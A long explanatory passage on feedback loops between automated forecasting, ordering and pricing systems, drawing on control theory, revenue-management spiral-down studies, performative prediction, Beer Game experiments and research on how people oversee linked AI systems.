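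*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extends the condition to any number of systems by arranging the gains in a table, or matrix. When the gains are constant, the condition holds if repeated multiplication by this matrix makes every disturbance shrink. The theorem also covers gains that change with the size of the disturbance.

### Why different speeds can help

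Linked systems are easier to predict if one finishes adjusting before the other acts, a condition engineers call timescale separation. The slower system then responds to the faster one's settled result rather than a partial correction.

*Sensitivity-Conditioning* (Picallo, Bolognani and Dörfler, 2021) gives a small example with two quantities. The first grows if left alone, while the second follows it and pushes it back. The pair is stable only if the second adjusts at more than twice its original speed. Otherwise the correction comes too late to contain the growth.

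At the retailer, the pricing system could act every eight weeks while the ordering system still acts weekly. With the same corrections of 0.6, an initial surplus of 100 chairs leads to a shortage of 80, then a surplus of 33, then a shortage of 24. The ordering system has removed most of the error by the time the price changes again.

Part of the improvement comes from correcting prices less overall, since one correction every eight weeks adds up to less than one every week. Speed and strength play much the same role in the mathematics. *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization* (2019) analyses a slow optimiser that adjusts a faster physical system, and the limit on the optimiser's speed is itself a small-gain condition.

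Picallo and colleagues note that separation makes the whole combination respond more slowly, because designers cannot make the fast system arbitrarily fast and have to slow the other one instead. A retailer that reviews prices every eight weeks may keep surplus chairs for two months before marking them down.

They propose telling the faster system in advance how the slower one is changing, so that it can adjust early. For the retailer, this could mean sending planned price changes to the ordering system before they take effect. Bianchi and Dörfler (2024), in *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*, prove that, under suitable conditions, an optimiser and the system it controls are stable even without timescale separation.

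### Flip-flopping and deadlock

In the rules so far, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. Many business rules instead switch at a threshold, such as a minimum order or a stock level that triggers a sale. In the next example, the forecast is still *F = 300 − 10P* and the order is still *Q = F*, but the pricing system charges $22 if the order is above 100 chairs and $18 otherwise.

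The forecast is 80 chairs at a price of $22 and 120 chairs at $18. An order of 120 leads to a price of $22, which leads to an order of 80, which leads to a price of $18 and another order of 120. No order and price are consistent with each other, so the systems alternate between the two orders for as long as they run. Near the threshold, a difference of one chair in the order changes the next forecast by 40 chairs.

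Timing can cause flip-flopping even when consistent plans exist. If the rule is reversed, so that orders above 100 chairs get the lower price of $18, then 120 chairs at $18 and 80 chairs at $22 are both consistent plans. The systems could still flip-flop if they start with an order of 120 and a price of $22, which do not match.

If the pricing system updates first, it cuts the price to $18 and the plan settles at 120 chairs. If the ordering system updates first, it cuts the order to 80 chairs and the price stays at $22. If both update at the same moment, each using the other's previous output, the plan moves from 120 chairs at $22 to 80 chairs at $18. The next update reverses both changes, and the systems never reach either consistent plan. Overnight programs that all read the previous day's files can behave like this. A small change to the schedule could then stop the alternation or lead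 to a different plan, without any change to the decision rules.

The planning loop can also deadlock when a new product is introduced, as the retailer's ordering and capacity systems can. No previous round has supplied a value, so the forecast, price and order each depend on another that has not been calculated yet. A loop that has run for years can deadlock in the same way after an outage if restarting the systems clears the stored values and each system requires a fresh input.

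Giving any one system a default value breaks the deadlock. The loop gain determines how much the choice of default matters. If a default forecast is 10 chairs too high, the error soon stops affecting the plans at a gain of 0.5, but keeps growing at a gain of 1.2.

### A semiconductor maker's production system

These examples are small enough to solve by hand, but a model of a whole production system usually requires simulation. *The Impact of Endogenous Demand on Push-Pull Production Systems* (Gonçalves, Hines and colleagues, 2004) presents such a model, based on a year-long field study at Intel. Gonçalves, Hines and Sterman published a journal version under the same title in 2005.

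The researchers conducted almost 100 interviews with planners and with managers in areas such as operations, forecasting and sales. They also read the company's decision guidelines and collected quarterly data on capacity, production, shipments, forecasts and market share. Intel had about 1,500 planners at the time, who used sophisticated planning software. The model represents the rules these people followed, not AI systems, but several departments were making linked decisions about the same stock.

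The company started silicon wafers based on long-term demand forecasts (push), but assembled and shipped chips in response to current customer orders (pull). Production took about 13 weeks, so a stock of unfinished chips between the two stages let the company fill orders faster than it could make chips from scratch.

In the model, customers respond to how reliably Intel fills their orders. They take six months on average to notice a change, and if service has become worse, some buy elsewhere. Losing these customers reduces demand, which eases the shortage. But the lower demand also reduces the forecast, so the factories start fewer wafers and the shortage lasts longer.

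Gonçalves and colleagues tested the model with one-month rises in demand. A 5% rise caused some instability, but the safety stocks absorbed it and the company still filled every order on time. A 20% rise used up the finished chips and then the unfinished ones, after which the whole system could respond only at the speed of new production.

Customers then began to leave. Their orders fell just as the additional chips became available, so the company's stock grew. The factories cut production, so the company was less able to fill orders when customers returned, and the cycle began again. The oscillation faded slowly, and market share stayed low for a long time after the one-month rise ended.

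When the researchers removed the customer response from the model, production still oscillated, but less. Low stocks and quick production cuts were cheaper if demand did not depend on availability, but if it did, the company did better with safety stocks and with factories that kept running when demand seemed weak. Cutting production was the wrong response in that case because the company's own shortage had partly caused the fall in orders that the factory managers saw.

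The field study makes the decision rules more realistic than those in the chair examples, but the results still come from simulations. The model leaves out new products, changes in competitors' service, and customers who inflate their orders during a shortage. Gonçalves and colleagues report that the main results held in further simulations with plausible amounts of order inflation.

### The difficulty of measuring gains

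The behaviour of the Intel model depended heavily on how strongly factory managers reacted to planned production and how strongly customers reacted to poor service. Data on the managers' response were proprietary and differed between factories, and data on the customers' response were unreliable or hard to obtain. Gonçalves and colleagues therefore tried a wide range of values for both.

A modest error in such an estimate can reverse a prediction. With the pricing rule *P = 32 − 0.12Q*, the plans diverge if a one-dollar price increase reduces sales by 10. If it reduces sales by 8, the gain is 0.96 and the plans settle, but very slowly. Few retailers know their customers' response to price this precisely, and it may change with the season or with a competitor's prices.

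Ordinary sales records can give a misleading estimate of how strongly customers respond to price cuts. The retailer cuts its prices when stock is high, often because demand has been weak, so the records may show few extra sales after a cut even if customers respond strongly. Changing prices at random for a while would give a better estimate, but some of those prices would lose money.

A correctly measured gain may also apply only under normal conditions. In the Intel simulations, customers' response to shortages had no effect after the 5% rise because the company still filled every order. A company that measured its loops during ordinary months would miss this link until it ran out of stock. Gains are harder to measure for language-model agents, because an agent that gives different answers to the same stock figures has no single gain.

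## Models of systems that learn from each other's results

The earlier models use fixed decision rules, but many forecasting systems update themselves from new sales records. Those records show what customers bought at the stock levels and prices the retailer offered, so a system that learns from them partly learns the effects of earlier ordering and pricing decisions. If it treats these effects as customer demand, its next forecast leads to similar decisions, and the resulting sales records seem to confirm the forecast.

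### Sales lost to empty shelves

Statisticians call a figure censored if they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. Sales figures are censored whenever a product sells out. If 120 customers want a garden chair and the shop has 110, the record shows 110 sales.

Suppose weekly demand is 80 or 120 chairs with equal probability, so the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 20. Each week the ordering system fills the shelf to the average plus a safety margin of half a standard deviation, or 110 chairs. Over a long season, the shop sells 80 chairs in quiet weeks and 110 in busy ones. Its recorded sales therefore average 95, with a standard deviation of 15, so the system stocks about 103 chairs the next season, then 97 and 93 in the two seasons after that.

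Stock keeps falling towards 80, where the shop would sell out every week and recorded sales would not vary. The safety margin shrinks along with the average because the system estimates both from the same censored records. With a margin of one full standard deviation, the shop would have started with 120 chairs and lost no sales, and its stock would not have begun to fall. It would have had 40 unsold chairs in a quiet week instead of 30.

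Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated a similar loop for a shop that restocks daily and loses any sale it cannot fill. They tested three forecasting methods over a simulated year, with targets of 80% to 99% of days without a stockout. With ordinary exponential smoothing, stock levels deteriorated after stockouts and service moved further and further from the target. The method did better at higher targets because sales then came closer to true demand.

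The other two methods used a Tobit model, which treats a sold-out day as evidence that demand was at least as high as the stock and estimates the unmet demand by assuming that demand follows a bell-shaped distribution. Its forecasts were more accurate and less biased than ordinary smoothing's at every target, and their accuracy did not depend on how often the shop sold out. A version that used hourly sales did best, because when a shop sells out at noon, its hourly records still show the full morning's demand.

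This remedy needs a reliable record of how much stock was available and a roughly correct assumed distribution. The more often a product sells out, the more the estimate depends on that assumption. The remedy can also count the same customer twice. If someone who finds no chairs buys a bench instead, the correction adds a lost chair sale, and the bench sale also raises the bench forecast.

Pedregal and Trapero call the collapse in their simulation unrealistic, because any inventory manager would use judgement to correct such forecasts. A retailer that passes forecasts straight to an automatic ordering system removes that correction, unless an overseer still checks for stockouts.

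### The spiral-down effect in airline pricing

Airlines faced a related problem when they automated the sale of seats at different fares. An airline that sells the same seats at a high and a low fare chooses a protection level, the number of seats it reserves for high-fare customers. Once only that many seats remain, it stops selling the low fare. After each flight, the airline updates its forecast of high-fare demand and sets a new protection level for the next flight.

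Littlewood's rule is a standard method for choosing the level. The airline protects another seat as long as the chance of selling it at the high fare is greater than the low fare divided by the high fare. If the low fare is 70% of the high fare, the airline protects a seat when the chance of selling it at the high fare is above 70%. The rule assumes that high-fare demand does not depend on whether low-fare tickets are available.

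Many customers would pay the high fare if they had to, but buy the low fare when it is available. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt studied what happens when an airline ignores this in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (2006). Selling more low-fare seats reduces high-fare sales, which lowers the forecast of high-fare demand. The airline then reserves fewer seats for high-fare customers and sells even more at the low fare.

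In a constructed example, a flight has 100 seats, and either 90 or 120 customers want to travel, with equal probability. All of them would pay the high fare of $200 but take the low fare of $100 if they can. The system keeps the same protection level, the number of seats reserved for the high fare, for a season of many flights. It then resets the level to the average number of seats sold per flight at the high fare. Littlewood's rule gives the same result for a symmetric forecast when the low fare is half the high one.

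A booking system might start by protecting 40 of a flight's 100 seats for customers who pay the high fare. The first 60 customers buy cheap tickets. If 90 customers come, the other 30 pay the high fare. If 120 come, 40 pay the high fare and 20 find the flight full. High-fare sales average 35, so the system protects 35 seats the next season, then 30, then 25.

| Seats protected | High-fare sales, 90 customers | High-fare sales, 120 customers | Average high-fare sales | Average revenue |
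|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | $19,000 |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 35 | $13,000 |
| 35 | 25 | 35 | 30 | $12,500 |
| 30 | 20 | 30 | 25 | $12,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | $10,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $9,500 |

Once the protection level reaches 10 seats, it halves each season and approaches zero. Protecting every seat would earn twice as much as protecting none, but even an airline that started by protecting every seat would lower the level to 95 seats, then 90. The flight carries 95 passengers on average at every protection level, so an overseer who watched only how full the planes were would see no change.

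### When protection falls, holds or rises

Counting the customers whom the airline turns away does not always stop the spiral, even though it looks like another case of censored demand. In the example, counting them raises the high-fare figure for a protection level of 40 from 35 to 45, and the level then climbs by 5 a season instead of falling. But if either 80 or 110 customers came, the level would fall by 5 a season even with everyone counted. The direction depends on whether average demand is above or below the number of seats, although protecting every seat is best in both cases.

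*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis, restates a result that Cooper and colleagues proved for the simplest case. In this case, the same number of customers comes for every flight, all of them are flexible, and the airline records everyone, including those it turns away. It forecasts from all its past records and applies Littlewood's rule. If there are fewer customers than seats, protection never rises from one flight to the next and reaches zero after a finite number of flights. If the number of customers equals the number of seats, protection stays where it started. If there are more customers than seats, protection rises until it equals the number of customers.

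Eijken gives the example of a flight with 60 seats, 50 customers and fares of 400 and 100. The airline begins with the best possible policy and earns 20,000 per flight. By flight 257 it earns 5,000, the lowest amount possible with 50 passengers. The number of seats reserved for the higher fare falls in steps of 10, and each level lasts about four times as long as the one before because old records delay the change. A manager who compared only recent flights could easily miss the trend.

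How the protection level changes also depends on the ratio of the two fares. Eijken restates another result, for an airline whose high-fare sales equal its protection level on average and which forecasts those sales with a normal distribution. If the low fare is more than half the high fare, Littlewood's rule sets protection below the average forecast, so the level spirals down. If the low fare is less than half, the level spirals up, and at exactly half it settles at a value that depends on chance. With an exponential distribution, the level spirals down if the low fare is more than about 37% of the high fare.

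The rule works as intended when no customers are flexible, all low-fare customers book before high-fare ones, and the airline observes all high-fare demand. An earlier conference paper, also titled *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004), describes this case and then simulates a small departure from it. The simulated flight has 100 seats, and its low fare is 70% of the high fare. The airline believes it has two separate groups of customers, but the middle third to arrive are flexible.

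The best protection level is 95 seats. The airline's mistaken model would set it at 70 if never updated, which would cost only about 6% of revenue at the simulated fares and arrival rates. When the airline instead updated the level from its own sales over 2,000 simulated flights, protection fell to zero, the worst possible value, and revenue fell to about a quarter below the best. More data made the decisions worse because the airline used it to refine the wrong model.

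### Modelling choice and doing without a forecast

The most direct remedy is to model what customers would buy from each set of available fares, so that the airline can recognise that cheap seats take sales from expensive ones. Eijken tested a version of a common airline method that allows for customers switching between fares. It reduced the spiral but did not eliminate it. The airline also has to estimate how many customers would pay more, but it learns little about this from flights where cheap seats never ran out.

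*Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization* (Van Ryzin and McGill, 2000) describes another approach, which adjusts the protection level without forecasting, according to how often certain seats fill. With two fares, the airline raises the level slightly after a flight if high-fare demand filled the protected seats, and lowers it slightly if it did not. If the low fare is 70% of the high fare, each increase is 0.3 of a step and each reduction is 0.7. The increases and reductions balance when the protected seats fill on 70% of flights, which is also the condition in Littlewood's rule.

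Van Ryzin and McGill proved that their procedure converges to the optimal protection levels. The airline needs to know only whether the protected seats filled, so it does not have to estimate how many customers it turned away. But the adjustments have to shrink over time for the levels to settle, which makes the procedure slow to respond to lasting changes in demand.

The optimality conditions behind the procedure also assume separate demand for each fare. In the constructed example, the protected seats fill only when 120 customers come, which happens on half of all flights whatever the protection level. If the low fare is 70% of the high one, the level therefore falls by 0.2 of a step per flight on average and drifts towards zero. The 2004 simulation used another stochastic approximation method, and protection fell to zero there too. Removing the forecast solves the problem of censored records,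 but the procedure still wrongly assumes that each fare has its own demand.

### Hidden feedback loops in machine learning

The same problem can arise in any machine-learning system whose decisions affect its later training data. In their early account, Sculley and colleagues distinguish hidden loops between two systems from direct loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own training data. For example, a program is in a direct loop if it learns which products customers like only from the products it chose to show them. Both kinds of loop are harder to detect if they develop gradually, which can happen when a company rarely retrains its models.

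An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners, and it can create a hidden loop. Suppose the retailer's pricing team starts reading the chair forecast from a log file. A change to the forecast then changes prices, and the resulting sales enter the forecaster's training data. The forecasting team may mistake the effect for a change in customer behaviour. Access controls would prevent this, but teams would have to request data they are used to taking without asking. Sculley and colleagues observe that engineers under deadline pressure use whatever signal is most convenient.

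A correction cascade begins when a team needs a prediction slightly different from the one an existing model gives. The team trains a small model to correct the existing model's output, and another team may then correct the correction. The ordering system that had adjusted to a forecast 10% too high was a cascade with one correction. Sculley and colleagues warn that a long cascade can create an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse.

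Sculley and colleagues suggest adding the information needed for the correction to the original model, or building a separate one. A team can also work from a frozen copy of another model's output until it has checked the new version. This prevents sudden changes, but the copy goes out of date and somebody has to maintain both versions. They base their account on experience and do not measure how often these problems occur or how much the remedies help.

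For direct loops, they suggest making some decisions at random or keeping part of the data free from the model's influence. Random decisions reveal the results of choices the system would not normally make. In the constructed airline example, closing the low fare on a few randomly chosen flights would reveal that every customer was willing to pay $200. The retailer could stock extra chairs in a few randomly chosen shops to find out how many it would sell if it never ran out. Shops kept out of an automatic pricing scheme could also serve as a hold-out group for monitoring.

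Exploration costs money when the usual decision was right. If only 30 of a flight's 90 customers would pay the high fare, closing the low fare earns $6,000 instead of the $9,000 from selling to all 90 at the low fare. Bandit algorithms are designed to limit this cost by exploring less as their estimates become more certain, but Sculley and colleagues caution that these algorithms may not work well with the number of possible actions in real problems. A retailer with thousands of products, each at many possible prices, could not try every combination.

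### A model trained on its own predictions

*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) examines how a model's errors change if it keeps learning from data that its predictions have influenced. One example is a model that predicts house prices. If buyers and sellers follow its predictions, those predictions partly determine the sale prices it later learns from.

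They describe the data at step *t* by a probability density *fₜ*, a curve showing how likely each value is. One round of training, predicting and collecting new data turns this curve into the next one:

*fₜ₊₁ = Dₜ(fₜ)*

Here *Dₜ* stands for everything that happens in the round. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the curve approaches one of two limits. For a forecasting problem, the curve describes the prediction errors, and the simplest case is

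*fₜ(x) = ψₜ f₀(ψₜx)*

The factor *ψₜ* squeezes or stretches the original curve. If it grows without limit, all the errors gather at zero. If it shrinks to zero, the errors spread out without limit, which Veprikov and colleagues call error amplification. Somebody has to measure or derive *ψₜ* for a particular company before using the theorem to predict which of these will happen there.

In the experiments, linear regression models learned from two artificial data sets of 2,000 records each. The researchers varied usage, the share of new records in which the model's prediction influenced the outcome, and what they call adherence, which set how far these outcomes scattered around the prediction. An adherence of zero meant that people followed the model exactly.

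With full usage and no scatter of outcomes around the predictions, the model's errors shrank towards zero. With full usage and an adherence value of 3, meaning that outcomes scattered around each prediction with three times the variance of the model's recent errors, the errors grew. With 10% usage and an adherence value of 0.9, they stayed almost the same. Most combinations of usage and adherence made the errors either shrink or grow.

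Shrinking errors here mean that the outcomes have come to match the predictions, whatever the original relationship in the data was. A retailer that stocks exactly as many chairs as it forecasts, and always sells out, will also record a perfect forecast. Its forecasting team can't tell from the accuracy score whether it understands demand well.

Veprikov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used only artificial data and simple linear models. They also tested a prediction that the errors grow or shrink by a constant factor at each step if the learning procedure never changes. A company would then be able to project the long-run result from a short record, but the experiments only partly confirmed the prediction.

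### When retraining settles

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. They asked when a model that is retrained again and again on the resulting data will settle. Their condition compares how strongly the data respond to the model with two properties of the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises:

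*ε < γ/β*

The sensitivity *ε* is the furthest the data distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. *γ* is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and *β* is an upper bound on how quickly the loss's slope changes as the data or parameters change. If the condition holds, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Otherwise, it may not converge.

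The ratio *γ/β* is 1 for a forecast of average sales that minimises squared error. Suppose a higher chair forecast leads to larger displays, which attract customers, so that average sales are 60 plus 0.4 times the forecast *F* and the sensitivity is 0.4. A forecast of 150 produces average sales of 120, which becomes the next forecast. The forecasts after that are 108 and about 103, approaching a stable value of 100. If each extra chair in the forecast led to more than one extra sale, retraining would move the forecast further from its stable value each time, just as a loop gain above 1 does in a planning loop.

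A stable model accurately predicts the data that arise under its own influence, but other models might lead to better results. The airline that protects no seats, for example, forecasts no high-fare sales and makes none, so it has no reason to change its forecast, even though it earns half of what it could. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss once its own effect on the data is counted. Finding the optimal model requires knowing how the data change with the model used, which ordinary retraining does not reveal.

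This condition covers one model that retrains alone. If two models learn from the same result, they can switch back and forth, like the ordering and pricing systems that update at the same moment. Suppose the chair forecast is 10 too high and the ordering system doesn't allow for this, leaving the retailer with 10 surplus chairs at the end of the week. Both systems retrain over the weekend to eliminate the surplus. The forecasting system lowers its forecast by 10, the ordering system starts subtracting 10 from it, and the retailer is 10 chairs short. The next weekend both reverse their corrections, and the surplus returns.

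Either system alone would have fixed the error in one weekend. Retraining them in alternate weeks would also work, because no surplus would be left for the second system to correct. But each model would then get new data half as often, and the forecasting and ordering teams would have to know that their systems were learning from the same surplus.

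## Studies of the people who run and oversee these systems

An overseer who spots a feedback loop early can freeze a price or correct a stock target before the loop does much damage. There is little direct evidence on how well people spot such loops when several AI systems act on the same stock. The closest studies looked at people who run a simulated supply chain themselves, read charts of stocks and flows, or correct a computer's forecasts.

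### The Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom simulation, developed at MIT, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player receives a delivery of beer, fills incoming orders and places an order with the next stage up. The factory player instead orders new production, which has no upper limit. In the traditional version, an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive if the supplier has enough. Production takes three weeks.

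Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week and each case of backlog costs $1. The players try to keep their team's total cost low, but they are not allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers order. Customers order four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 on.

For *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a working paper that became his 1989 article of the same name, Sterman collected 48 games over four years, played by 192 MIT students and business executives. The players kept their records by hand, and many games had large bookkeeping errors. Sterman discarded those games and analysed the remaining 11, with 44 players. The discarded games tended to be more extreme and have higher costs, so the results slightly overstate how well the players did.

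The average team's costs were ten times the benchmark, which Sterman calculated by simulating four players that had the same limited information and followed one simple ordering rule with the best settings he could find. Customer demand rose only once, by four cases, but the factory's orders climbed from 4 cases to an average peak of 32. Stock and orders swung in cycles of about 21 weeks. The worst backlog averaged 35 cases and usually came between weeks 20 and 25. By weeks 25 to 30, the players typically had a surplus, which peaked at 40 cases on average.

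### How the players ordered

Sterman fitted the same kind of rule to each player's orders:

*order = expected incoming orders + a × (S − stock − w × pipeline stock)*

Orders cannot fall below zero, and backlog counts as negative stock. *S* is the player's target, *a* is the share of the shortfall the player tries to correct each week, and *w* is the weight on pipeline stock. When *a* and *w* both equal 1, this is the order-up-to rule, and those settings also performed best in the benchmark simulation. When *w* = 0, the player ignores each order until it arrives, as the ordering system did when it turned a shortage of 100 garden chairs into a surplus of 200.

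The rule explained 71% of the variance in orders for the average player. On average, players took only 34% of their pipeline stock into account (*w* = 0.34), and five of the 44 players took more than two-thirds into account.

One factory player ignored pipeline stock (*w* = 0) and corrected 65% of the gap each week (*a* = 0.65). With a three-week production delay, a rule that ignores pipeline stock produces growing swings whenever *a* is above 0.618. The distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later held 69 cases in stock. Another team's factory player received larger orders from the distributor, peaking at 50 cases, but the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's because this player counted the whole pipeline and corrected 35% of the gap each week.

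Sterman also simulated the games with each player replaced by the rule fitted to that player. Costs fell by only about 5%, mainly because the rules' orders did not vary erratically from week to week. A company that trains a program to imitate its experienced buyers might get a similarly small benefit, because the program would also learn to neglect pipeline stock.

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a large swing, with demand rising to between 12 and 40 cases and then falling to between 0 and 12. Many said they needed better forecasts of customer demand, and some did not believe the true figures. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings.

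Sterman suggests that the problem in many markets is that competing firms do not know what the others have on order. He does not believe that real managers forget their own orders. Separate databases can likewise prevent one part of a company from seeing what another has ordered.

### When everyone knows the demand

Sterman's players did not know what customers would order, so they had some reason to react to a rise in orders. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed that reason by telling 44 business students at the University of Minnesota that customers would order between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely. This information stayed on the board throughout the game. A computer kept the records, and each student earned between $5 and $25, depending on the team's costs.

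The students' orders became more variable from stage to stage, and the students gave too little weight to pipeline stock, even though everyone knew that demand followed a stable pattern. They could have avoided this bullwhip effect by passing on each incoming order. Croson and Donohue found similar results in an informal session with 20 members of a logistics managers' association, many of whom already knew the game.

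In a second experiment, another 44 students could see the stock and backlog of all four stages. This reduced the average variance of a player's orders by about a third. The improvement came mainly from players further from the customer, who could see a shortage building at the stages closer to the customer and prepare for it. Players near the customer ordered much as before, and players still tended to neglect pipeline stock.

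*Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) repeated the comparison with larger groups at two universities. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if seeing the other stages' stock had no effect.

| Sample | Players | Median order variance, own stock visible | Median order variance, all stock visible | *p* |
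|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (original) | 88 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 0.056 |
| Dallas | 260 | 20.5 | 17.6 | 0.221 |
| Madison | 224 | 30.9 | 19.8 | 0.048 |

Katok and Hyndman call this a partial replication because the difference had the same direction everywhere but was statistically significant only in Madison. A few players in each new sample placed enormous orders, which distorted the averages, so the medians are more informative. Some of the Dallas students also played from home. Sharing stock figures probably helps, but it does not make people order well. In Croson and Donohue's original experiment, customer demand had a variance of about 7, and the median player's orders varied almost twice as much even with all stock visible.

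In later experiments, customers ordered the same amount every week and all the players knew this, but their own orders still swung. This may be because players could not rely on each other to order sensibly. Extra stock at each stage reduced the swings, perhaps because it protected players from each other's mistakes.

### Reading stocks and flows from a chart

An overseer usually reads charts rather than placing orders. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) tested a skill this requires in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* They showed people a graph of how many customers entered and left a shop each minute. Most could say when the largest number entered or left, but fewer than half could say when the shop was fullest. It is fullest when departures overtake arrivals, but many people chose the time when arrivals exceeded departures by the most.

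Cronin and colleagues found that people still made the error with simpler graphs, familiar settings and stronger motivation. They attributed the error to a "correlation heuristic", the assumption that a stock rises and falls in step with the flows into and out of it.

At the retailer, an overseer could make this mistake with garden chairs. Suppose that sales stay at 100 a week and stock starts at 200:

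| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 140 | 130 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 90 |
| Stock at end of week | 240 | 270 | 290 | 300 | 300 | 290 |

Deliveries fall from week 2 onwards, but stock keeps growing until week 4. An overseer who sees only the delivery chart may think the surplus is already shrinking. Plotting stock would prevent this particular mistake, but many dashboards show orders, sales and price changes, which are all flows.

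The experiments suggest that an overseer may also forget about corrections already on the way and blame customers for swings that the company's own systems caused. If the overseer then asks for a better forecast, the loop will continue.

However, overseers may do better than Sterman's players, who had to place orders quickly in a game that lasted about 90 minutes. An overseer may have years of experience and time to investigate, and can look at every stage, stop a system and ask colleagues what they have changed. On the other hand, the players had only one product and one kind of decision to follow. None of these experiments measured whether a person could spot a loop among several automated systems, so they show which mistakes are plausible but not how often overseers make them.

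Croson and Donohue credit a reviewer with the point that their results support automated ordering, because software can reliably count pipeline stock. But if overseers can override the software, they may reintroduce the error of failing to account for that stock.

### Manual changes to forecasts

In many companies, a program produces a forecast and a planner then adjusts it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse. Planners who make a large change may have information that the program doesn't use, such as the date of a promotion, while small changes may only be reactions to noise.

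Planners were much more likely to improve a forecast by lowering it than by raising it. Their increases were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a program's decisions about which products to stock. Overrides reduced profitability by almost 6% on average but helped with products whose sales were still growing, for which past data are a poor guide. Both studies suggest that people add most when they have information the program lacks.

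Neither study was designed to trace an override through linked systems, where it becomes another input to the loop. Suppose the retailer's forecast is 100 chairs a week and a planner raises it to 120. With a three-week lead time, the stock target rises from 300 to 360, so the ordering system buys 60 more chairs than usual.

If customers still want 100 chairs a week, the extra 60 go unsold. The pricing system cuts the price in response to the surplus, and the shop sells 120 chairs a week until the extra chairs are gone. The planner's forecast now looks right and the program's looks 20 too low, so the planner may feel justified in raising the next forecast. The same sales also raise the program's next forecast.

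A company that checks whether overrides improve accuracy should therefore also check whether they changed the sales figures used to judge them. It could withhold a random selection of planned overrides from the ordering system and track sales of those products.

### A better forecast in an otherwise unchanged company

*A Modeling Approach for Measuring the Performance of a Human-AI Collaborative Process* (Sankaran, Palomino and colleagues, 2022) simulates the opposite change, in which a machine-learning program takes over forecasting from people. A fictitious company forecasts its sales and customer returns, and each month manufactures the difference. The old forecasts come from a simple rule, meant to represent human judgement, that adjusts gradually to recent figures. The new ones come from recurrent neural networks, a type of model suited to sequential data.

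The networks reduced the mean squared error of sales forecasts by 87% and of returns forecasts by 81%. But when the researchers simulated the whole company, lost sales fell by only 39% and stock by 6%.

Part of the difference arises because squaring the errors exaggerates the improvement. The typical error in the sales forecast fell by about 64%, not 87%. The rest involves how the company adjusted capacity. It could add up to 20% when deliveries ran late, and it removed the extra over two months once the pressure eased. The old forecasts missed the troughs in demand, so the company overproduced in quiet months and had spare stock when demand rose again. The networks predicted the troughs accurately, which removed that accidental buffer. Capacity then fell too quickly between peaks, and the company lost sales.

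Sankaran and colleagues changed the capacity rule so that extra capacity took four months to disappear instead of two:

| Time to remove extra capacity | Lost sales, old forecasts | Lost sales, neural networks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 29.1 | 17.9 | −39% |
| 4 months | 26.1 | 10.3 | −61% |

The change helped the company much more with the new forecasts than with the old ones, and raised stock by only about 1%. An overseer who judged the forecasting program by its accuracy would have had no reason to look at the capacity rule. One who looked only at lost sales would have seen a clear improvement and might not have realised that a larger one was possible.

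The simulation used artificial data and replaced the human forecasters with a formula. That formula ignored seasons even though sales were seasonal, which made the networks look especially good. Customer demand also did not respond to the company's performance, so the simulation could not include a feedback loop through customers. The results are better evidence that improving one system can expose a weakness in another than they are of how large the effect would be in a real company.

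### Obstacles to following what happened

The Gradient Institute has examined why groups of language-model agents are hard to oversee even when one organisation controls them all. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents that are safe individually can still be unsafe as a group. In one of the six failure modes they describe, agents pursue goals that make sense individually but together lead to a poor result. They set out to identify possible failures and ways to analyse them, not to estimate how much damage each would cause.

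The institute's 2026 study, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, examines the overseer's difficulties in more detail. One is that the record of a task is split between agents. At the retailer, the forecasting system may log its estimate, the ordering system its purchase and the pricing system its markdown, with no common reference linking these decisions. Sometimes the record is complete but so long that an investigator cannot tell which step mattered.

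Harm may also emerge from many actions that were each reasonable, with no decisive step to find, which the study calls diffuse causation. For example, the ordering and pricing systems each corrected 60% of a stock error, and the swings grew only when both were running. An investigator who looks for the faulty decision will either find nothing or blame whichever system acted last.

The systems' speed also makes them hard to oversee. If the retailer's systems make 5,000 price changes a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, checking them takes almost 42 hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that reviewers under this kind of load may develop automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated result without checking it independently. Repeated requests for approval can also tire them until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills needed to notice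 a mistake. These problems can all develop long before anything visibly goes wrong.

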